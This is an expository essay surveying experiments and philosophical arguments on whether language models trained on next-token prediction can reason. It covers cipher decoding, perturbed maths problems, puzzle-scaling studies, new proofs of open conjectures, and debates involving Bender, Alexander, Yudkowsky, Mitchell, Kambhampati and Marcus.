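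In the cipher known as rot-13, every letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The rule is the same for every message. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, nevertheless predicted that next-token training would make models better at decoding likely sentences than unlikely ones. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with improbable ones to make a second set, and shuffled the words of the second set to make a third. One sentence went through these stages:

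- Are they now building a bridge of their own?
- Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?
- Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. It also did worse with rarer ciphers. With a shift of 12 places, which appears online less than a hundredth as often as rot-13, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

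McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

p(message | code) ∝ p(code | message) · p(message)

The second factor matters when the system is unsure of some letters, whereas a system that applies the cipher perfectly gives every wrong message a first factor of zero. Suppose the correct word is "jungle" and the letters favour it over "bridge" by 5 to 1, but "bridge" is 20 times as likely in that sentence. The product then favours "bridge" by 4 to 1, so the model gets the word wrong.

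A person reading smudged handwriting makes the same kind of guess, and it is usually a good one. The result shows that GPT-4 could decode the cipher only imperfectly and filled the gaps with likely words. It must have done some decoding, because guessing likely words could not have recovered 13% of the shuffled sentences.

Encoding and decoding are the same operation in rot-13, since shifting a letter 13 places twice returns it to where it started. But GPT-4 encoded only 21% of the ordinary sentences correctly, compared with 51% for decoding. When a model encodes a sentence, it has to write an improbable string of letters.

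McCoy and colleagues claim that such cases are harder for language models, not impossible, and they did not ask for written steps in most of their tests. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which writes out its reasoning. Its accuracy on rot-13 still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. How common the task was mattered much less than in the earlier tests. For example, o1-preview was right 99.9% of the time when forming acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, and 100% of the time when using first letters.

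A difference reappeared when the tasks became harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted them more reliably into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more reasoning tokens on some rare tasks even when it got them right. Reinforcement learning had reduced the effects of next-token training without removing them.

### New numbers in old problems

GSM8K is a popular set of school word problems that need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. Its test questions are public, so a model may have met them in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. In other sets they lengthened the questions or added a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing. The 25 models they tested saw eight worked examples and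 wrote out their steps. These are the scores of five of them:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
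| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers had the weakest effect. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, possibly because they had memorised some of the originals. But a score based on 100 questions is uncertain by several points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the study's statistical test ignored this uncertainty, and found no significant differences once they allowed for it. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from Ivanova's assumptions, but do not share those assumptions.

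GSM-Symbolic also treats the spread of scores across its 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. However, a model with an independent 79% chance of getting each question right would have a standard deviation of about four points across sets of 100 questions. Gemma 2 9B, which averaged 79%, had a standard deviation of three points, so its spread adds no evidence of fragile reasoning beyond its average score.

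Longer questions give stronger evidence about the small models. Gemma 2 9B lost almost half its accuracy when the questions had two more clauses, even though the arithmetic was hardly more difficult. But o1-preview lost no accuracy, so the problem did not affect every model trained on next-token prediction.

The irrelevant clause lowered all of these scores. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models turn statements into operations because similar statements in their training data required an operation.

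Some of these mistakes are clear. In one question, prices were 10% lower last year and the customer pays now, but o1-preview used last year's prices. Other questions are more ambiguous. In one, the task is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think it was mentioned for a reason. The scores therefore reflect both failures of reasoning and guesses about what the questions mean.

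### Puzzles that get longer

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be enlarged without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take at least 31 moves and ten take at least 1,023.

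The models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B. On easy puzzles, standard models did at least as well as reasoning models. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones both scored close to zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which scores collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

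Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The study had marked models wrong for not solving cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds k people is enough only if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs, so the limit for a boat that holds three is five pairs.

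Lawsen also objected that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens per move, the Tower of Hanoi takes about 41,000 tokens with 12 disks and 82,000 with 13, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. The models failed well before that, at seven to nine disks. Lawsen attributes this to the models stopping early to keep their answers short, and one model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always got it right, though there were few trials.

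The revised version of the study drops the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models also make illegal moves long before length becomes a problem, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. The program is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model could have memorised one of the many Tower of Hanoi programs in textbooks and on websites.

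Any system that makes occasional slips should show some collapse, since one wrong move spoils the solution. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show that it was not simply carrying out one procedure with a small, constant risk of error on each move. It was almost always right with five disks. If that means 97% of the time, the same error rate per move would make it right 78% of the time with eight disks, but it was almost never right with that many. In some cases it made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12.

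The models mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has a solution of 11 moves. This is the most telling failure because neither the length limit nor the impossible cases can explain it. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Both explanations could be true, and the second would be another case of the frequency effect in the cipher tests.

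*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that later solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system gave each move to a separate call to a language model and used voting to catch errors. This suggests that the models of 2025 could make the individual moves and failed only in long answers. The result is weaker evidence about puzzles that require a search. The collapse is best read as a finding about reasoning models from early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

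### Chains of thought outside the training data

One difficulty with all these studies is that outsiders do not know what the models trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on strings of letters. They used two operations. One replaced each letter with the letter 13 places on, so APPLE became NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, so ABCD became BCDA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write the intermediate string.

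On combinations from the training data, the models got the whole chain right 100% of the time. When trained on every combination except the second operation applied twice, they got that combination right 0.01% of the time. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four.

Sometimes the written steps were wrong but the answer was right. When asked to apply the two operations in an order it hadn't learned, a model that had learned only the other order wrote the intermediate string for the order it knew. It still reached the right answer every time, because the two operations give the same result in either order.

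Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains of thought reproduce patterns from training and become "a brittle mirage" outside it. Their experiments show that next-token training can produce such a model, but they are weak evidence that it must, because nothing in training on only four-letter strings pushes a network to learn a rule for other lengths. The taxi models trained on shortest routes failed after detours for a similar reason. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of the missing combination, at a rate of about 1.5 in 10,000, their models learned it quickly. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on simple combinations of operations carried over to more complex ones.

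Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. If Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and B is the largest possible loss, then with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

This is an upper limit on the loss, so it is consistent with failure on unfamiliar problems but does not imply it. Once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least B, and the theorem no longer constrains the loss.

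The claim that a large model can reason only about problems similar to its training data is hard to test, because whenever the model solves a problem, someone can say that the training data must have contained something similar. The claim is meaningful only if its defenders specify in advance which problems would count as too different.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics come close to meeting such a specification, since no text contains the answer. One such problem was to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians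 verified the proof, according to the news site The Decoder. For some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs.

This was the first of many such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

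Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the "intellectual whiplash" of reading about an illusion of thinking one minute and gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad the next. The new proofs are stronger evidence of reasoning than the medals, because Olympiad problems have known solutions and many books contain similar problems.

When a model proves an open conjecture and the proof has been checked, the model cannot have recalled the proof, because its training data did not contain one. Luck is implausible, because every step of a long argument has to hold. Checking also ensures that the argument does not merely sound right, as an essay or explanation might.

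The model may still have recalled the parts of a new proof, which can combine known techniques in a new way, as many human proofs do. Mirzadeh and colleagues claim that language models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data", and each step of a new proof may well resemble a step in some paper. But the training data did not show which steps to take for this problem or in what order, and finding that out is most of the work of a proof.

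The proof also doesn't show how the model found it. The finished text would look the same whether the model followed one line of thought or tried thousands and discarded the failures. The proof doesn't show how often the model fails on comparable problems either, and a list of solved problems can't fill that gap because it omits failed attempts.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

The models of late 2026 still make elementary mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 136 easy tasks, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. They wrote four versions of each, with different names, layouts or details but the same logic, and asked 18 models every question six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers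 in a row:

| Model | One answer right | All 16 answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time. Its actual figure is higher because its mistakes are concentrated in about 2% of the questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. It got the rest right nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

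A model that failed one version of a task usually handled the other three. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the tasks with any mistake had mistakes in only one version. Researchers look for this pattern to show that a model lacks a general method. But the models often failed the same version. In one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed on one version, which had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three versions had 11 in total. That version was probably harder in some way, although reviewers had judged all four to have the same logic.

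Visual errors, such as miscounting overlapping objects, account for 73% of the wrong answers and have little to do with reasoning in words. On tasks involving mathematics and symbols, including reversing and editing strings, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right 98.3% of the time. Written reasoning made a large difference on these tasks for Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 97.5% with high effort and 55.1% with low. On vision tasks, it scored 69.9% with high effort and 66.8% with low.

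One type of error resembles those in the cipher tests. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked the altered detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers, though only some of the questions could produce them. The tendency to follow familiar text has weakened a great deal since GPT-4 but persists.

People make such mistakes too. Four people answered one version of each candidate question, and three of the four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. On the tasks in the final test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. The comparison isn't exact, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had failed and most people had passed. They also asked each person only once, so their results don't show how many people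 would give 16 correct answers in a row.

Language models also do poorly on long, loosely defined work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

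GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded against Epoch's standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Astra was far ahead on Kelly's easy questions, and the two models are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A single reasoning ability would not produce three different rankings, so the tests must also depend on other things, such as visual perception, persistence and judgement about what matters.

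### How far behaviour can settle the question

A single success, such as a checked proof, can refute a claim that models are unable to do something. Failures refute a claim that a model is reliable, but they show an inability only if they persist despite better prompts, more written steps and more attempts. Several limits that researchers reported in 2023 and 2024 disappeared with these changes.

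A test can also rule out one explanation at a time. Changing the numbers in a question checks for memorised answers, and shuffling its sentences checks for guesses based on likely words. Suppose a careful reasoner would miss the question about the small kiwis 10% of the time, and a system that turns every number into an operation would miss it 90% of the time. A model that misses such questions about a quarter of the time, as o1-preview did, fits neither description. It may reason through some questions and follow a habit on others, or do both at once with varying success, whereas the choice between reasoning and pattern matching assumes that one process produces all the answers.

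When two processes would give the same answer, researchers cannot tell from the answer which one a model used, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition. Asking more questions can rule out some processes, but it cannot distinguish those that give the same answer to every question anyone can ask. Researchers can tell those apart only with probes and interventions.

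## The arguments over whether next-token predictors reason

People can accept all these experimental results and still disagree about whether language models reason, because they define reasoning differently. Some say a model reasons if it reaches sound conclusions on problems that are new to it. Others also require that its intermediate steps cause the conclusion. Still others require that the model understand what the steps mean.

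A system can meet one of these standards without meeting another. An old theorem-proving program reaches sound conclusions about triangles, and each line of its proof produces the next, but few people would say it understands what a triangle is. A pupil can understand every step of a long division and still get the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 often settled on the right answer to a recall question before it wrote out its reasoning, so the written steps probably did little to cause the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku did use its cosine value in the next step of its calculation, but it had invented that value, so the reasoning was unsound.

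Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from each other. This definition does not require understanding what the steps mean. In a *Nature* commentary summarised in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue, mainly from behaviour, that current AI is generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they consider increasingly demanding evidence, from ordinary conversation to olympiad medals and revolutionary discoveries, much as we do when judging people. Such evidence bears directly on whether a model reaches sound conclusions, but only indirectly on how it reaches them or what it understands.

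### The octopus

The best-known argument that language models grasp nothing comes from the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation between expressions, such as words on a page, and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them:

M ⊆ E × I

M contains pairs (e, i) of an expression and an intent it can serve. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a real window, so meaning connects language to something outside it. Their argument runs as follows:

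1. Learning meaning requires learning how expressions relate to something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives nothing but expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not contain enough information to learn that relation.
4. Such a system therefore cannot learn meaning.

To support the third premise, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus manages small talk, but when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can only send something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.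 GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller sent it a similar plea.

Bender and Koller predicted that any system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of this kind. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the example no longer shows something such systems can't do. The octopus was also at a disadvantage because it had read only two people's messages, while a language model has read thousands of pages about bears. Bender and Koller can still argue that a model that gives good advice doesn't know what a bear is.

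The Othello network is evidence against the third premise, at least for structure. It received only lists of moves, yet it learned to represent the board and used that representation to choose moves. But it could not have recognised a wooden Othello board, just as the octopus could not pick out a coconut. In 2022, Jack Merullo and colleagues tested how far a text-trained model is from connecting words to images. They linked an image network to a language model through a single linear map and trained only the map. The language model could then describe pictures, so the structure it had learned from text already matched that of the images fairly well. However, training the map required pictures with captions, so text alone had not supplied the connection.

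Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) question the first premise instead. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, which text can reveal. Their argument is most plausible for words such as "prime", since nobody can point at a prime number. Bender and Koller allow that intents can be about abstract things, such as bank accounts, but still place those things outside language.

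Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and imagine a model trained on code without any sample inputs or outputs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provides some of this missing information, because a checker runs the code and scores the model on the outputs. By their definition, a model trained this way gets evidence about what programs mean. Their argument therefore applies more strongly to a model trained on text alone than to a finished chatbot.

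The octopus argument also leaves open whether a model can reach sound conclusions. Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, pointed out in 2022 that logic does not depend on content. If every wug is a dax and Pim is a wug, then Pim is a dax, whatever a wug is.

### Parrots and communicative intent

In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together according to probability "without any reference to meaning". Most of their paper concerned other risks, such as energy use and biased training data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded in December 2022, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender replies that people do reuse each other's phrases, but because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate.

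Bender has not changed her position on the octopus. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, she argues that "the meaning is not in the text" (Bender, 2026). In one of her examples, A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take the umbrella, and B answers, "I didn't say that." B had said only that it was raining, and A inferred the rest from what she assumed about his thoughts. According to Bender, readers do the same with a text whose author is absent. In the octopus thought experiment, Bender and Koller had already argued that A makes sense of the octopus's messages by assuming an intent that isn't there.

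If readers supply the meaning of a model's answers, a more helpful answer is not evidence that the model understands. But "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines understanding as working out the intent behind an expression, which researchers can test. They can look for hidden states that represent what a speaker in a conversation has committed to, change them, and see whether the model's account of the conversation changes to match. A positive result would be evidence against the claim that models learn only patterns in form. It would not show that the model has communicative intents of its own, which Bender also requires for communication.

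Defenders of language models sometimes reply that Deafblind people acquire concepts without sight or hearing. Bender calls the comparison dehumanising and objects that nobody has shown the models to have inner lives or relationships. The comparison also doesn't answer her argument about text. Helen Keller learned words through touch, from a teacher who was with her, so she had far more to learn from than the octopus did.

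### "It was trained to predict, so it only predicts"

Another argument starts from the training objective:

1. Training rewarded the model only for predicting the next token.
2. A system does only what its training rewarded.
3. Predicting the next token is not reasoning.
4. The model therefore does not reason.

The first premise is false for a finished chatbot, which has also been trained with preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander rejects the second premise even for next-token training, because he thinks it confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, but someone doing algebra is not thinking about survival or sex, and a monk can use a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction to choose celibacy.

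Alexander compares people and models at each level. Evolution produced brains that learn, just as AI companies produced networks that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting what its senses will register next, much as a language model learns by predicting tokens. A child learns addition partly because knowing addition helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". At the level below, learning has produced procedures that need not resemble prediction. Alexander admits that evolution corresponds to the companies and not to next-token training, but thinks the evolutionary comparison makes the point easier to see.

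He also describes how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a literal case of next-token prediction. Anthropic's researchers found that the model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions. To compare this count with the width of the line, the model in effect rotates such curves. Training for prediction produced this procedure, but describing the model as "predicting the next token" does not explain how the procedure works.

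The best reply to Alexander is that his analogy answers an objection but doesn't show that language models reason. Evolution also produced jellyfish, which can't do algebra, so a training objective that allows reasoning may still fail to produce it. The objective can also affect how the resulting system behaves. People crave sugar because it once helped them survive, and GPT-4 decoded likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones. Someone who says "it only predicts" may mean that such effects make the model unreliable, which is reasonable but a much weaker claim than that the model cannot reason.

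A reader of Astral Codex Ten objects that people do more than predict words, since they also have motives for what they say and evaluate it. Later training adds something similar to a model. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a dirty joke that most likely ends in a swear word. ChatGPT might be able to predict that word, but it will often give a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing.

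Looking inside networks is the best way to test both sides' claims. Training on prediction can produce more than statistics about which words follow which, since Claude 3.5 Haiku computed an intermediate result, Texas, and used it to get from Dallas to Austin. Other evidence counts against Alexander's claim that models do ordinary mathematics much as people do, for example by carrying the one. Haiku used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59, and the researchers who traced them found no sign of carrying.

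### Predictors, not imitators

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues against the view some hold that a model trained mostly on text written by people cannot become more capable than they are. He argues that predicting what a writer will write can take more ability than the writer needed to write it.

Yudkowsky gives examples of text that is easier to write than to predict, including a list of numbers with their prime factors and a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute but, in practice, impossible to reverse, so someone can easily write the list of hashes, but a reader can't predict the text that follows each one. Yudkowsky also makes up the phrase "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that could give "mongo" a 20% chance before he wrote it would have to know him extraordinarily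 well. Mistakes are also hard to predict, though people make them without trying. An actress who can predict exactly which mistakes you will make, and makes them when she plays you, is not as error-prone as you are.

The loss keeps falling as predictions improve, so it rewards abilities beyond those of the person who wrote the text. Yudkowsky overstates this point about the task when he calls predicting text "harder than being an actual human". One reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* replied that being human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people are better at it. A fair comparison has to set a standard of performance for both tasks. Making good enough predictions of what you will see to live an ordinary life is much easier than predicting the web almost perfectly, but perfectly predicting what you will see would also be superhuman.

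The same reader also objected to the title because it describes what the models are, while the argument covers only the task they were trained on. People who conclude that a model "only predicts" also infer what the system is from its training task alone.

In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even a small version of GPT-3 at guessing the next token of web text. This supports Yudkowsky, but it also shows that better prediction does not mean better reasoning, since those people could surely reason better than a small GPT-3.

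A model can also outperform the people it learned from. Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500 when it nearly always chose the most probable move. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move that most of them would choose is often better than any one player's choice. This demands less of the model than the route Yudkowsky describes, because the model averages out the players' errors and doesn't have to reason more deeply than they do.

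His argument shows that training rewards predictors for becoming more skilled than the writers they predict, but training may be unable to produce that skill. For example, partly understanding a good hash function barely improves a model's predictions, so the model can't learn the rest gradually. If making predictors larger stopped improving them wherever a prediction required more skill than the writer had, the incentive would matter little in practice.

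### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that reasoning models give better answers than earlier ones, but doubts that good answers reveal a general ability. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she compares models to students. A student who has memorised a solution can perform well without being competent, and will fail when the problem changes slightly. A competent student can also perform badly, for example by freezing in an exam.

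She therefore wants experiments to include controls. One AI system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers could still answer them when researchers withheld the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues gave reasoning models visual puzzles based on simple concepts and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the puzzles were presented as text, the models often got the right answer while stating a rule based on superficial features. When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy dropped sharply, but the models sometimes stated the right rule and failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images. A weakness of the test is that a model's stated rule may not be the one it used.

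Mitchell calls an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture creative because it combined two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way. But she also recalls a decades-old program by Douglas Lenat that produced hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas and left a person to find the few good ones. She wants to know how many wrong paths OpenAI's model tried and how it identified the right one. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that anyone can look at the chain of thought. But OpenAI released a rewritten summary, produced by two people with the help of another model, so outsiders cannot count the failed attempts.

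Her doubts about a particular ability would weaken if a model passed the controls and kept succeeding when the problems varied. Failing a control would show that the result is poor evidence of reasoning, but not that the model cannot reason at all. She also hopes interpretability research will reveal what the models are doing.

### Do the written steps matter?

Kambhampati disputes the assumption that a reasoning model reasons because it writes text that looks like reasoning. In 2025, his group trained models on a formal task with written steps. Models trained on wrong or irrelevant steps gave answers no worse than those of models trained on correct steps. Models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still got the right answer. Kambhampati compares the written steps to mumbling to jog your memory, where it hardly matters which words you use.

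His working hypothesis is that the models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The written text makes the model more likely to produce something similar to solutions in its training data. A checker rewards correct attempts, which would explain why the models have improved most in mathematics and programming.

Another 2025 study, by researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. This supports Kambhampati's warning against taking every step seriously. But the remaining steps had a larger effect, and people's rough notes also contain many redundant lines.

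His own group's result shows only that meaningful steps are unnecessary for some tasks. A row of dots can let a network do more computation in parallel, but it cannot record the order of five cups after each swap for later steps to use. The decisive test is to change an intermediate result and see whether the answer changes as the logic requires. If it does, that step helped cause the answer, even if the rest of the text was padding.

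New proofs can count against "approximate retrieval" only if Kambhampati specifies how different a problem can be from the training data before retrieval fails.

### Abstraction and human error

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn from examples without acquiring rules that apply to every case. In one demonstration, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it output 1110, whereas people see at once that the rule is to copy every digit.

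Induction heads are a partial answer to Marcus's argument, because they can copy tokens in random sequences that never occurred in training. Marcus's network had separate weights for each digit, so learning to copy one digit taught it nothing about copying another, whereas a transformer uses the same weights at every position. But the transformers that could not extend "let x = 4" to longer sequences than those in training failed as Marcus would expect. A network that learned, without outside tools, to apply a particular rule to inputs of any kind and length would show that he was wrong about that rule.

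Marcus also points to the models' unreliability. The usual reply is that people make mistakes too, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. When Apple's researchers reported that models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, Marcus agreed that many people fail with eight disks, but he answered that we invented computers to do such tasks reliably. That is a fair demand of a machine, but a system can fall short of it and still reason, as people do. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants AI to apply an algorithm reliably whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

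The comparison with people works best for slips, where someone has a method but applies it carelessly. More time and a chance to check the result should help that person much more than someone without a method. Many failures from 2023 and 2024 disappeared when models could write longer chains of thought, which suggests that at least some were slips. Failures that persist despite more time and checking are better evidence for Marcus's view.

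### How much of the dispute is about words?

Shanahan thinks part of the problem is how we talk about language models. In his 2022 essay *Talking About Large Language Models*, he considers a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". He says we have really asked the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He accepts words such as "knows" as convenient shorthand but warns that they make the model seem more human than it is. People may need to live with these systems for a long time before they learn how best to describe them.

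In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott similarly complained that researchers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that the programs understood. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced. The name "reasoning model" can lead to the same mistake. Mitchell mentions a philosopher who distinguished 25 types of understanding, and doubts that any one of them is the real one. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and his colleagues, likewise suggests that AI may have general intelligence in one sense but not in another.

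Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that the dispute is not just semantic, because people draw conclusions from the words. Many who say that AI cannot really think go on to predict that it will never discover anything new, or will always fail to extend a line of reasoning to an unfamiliar case. This year's proofs count heavily against those predictions. Masley also thinks that avoiding human words can mislead as much as using them, if it implies that a model lacks abilities it has. Nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts things, although only people and animals once did. He does not claim that models have conscious experiences, and argues that thinking mostly does not require them.

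One way to find which part of a disagreement is about words is to ask both sides to predict what a model will do on new problems and what will happen when researchers change its hidden states. If Kambhampati and Bubeck gave different answers, an experiment could show which of them was right. Bender and Alexander might give the same answers and still disagree about whether the model understands, because Bender requires communicative intent. Further experiments on the model wouldn't settle that unless the two first agreed on what counts as intent.
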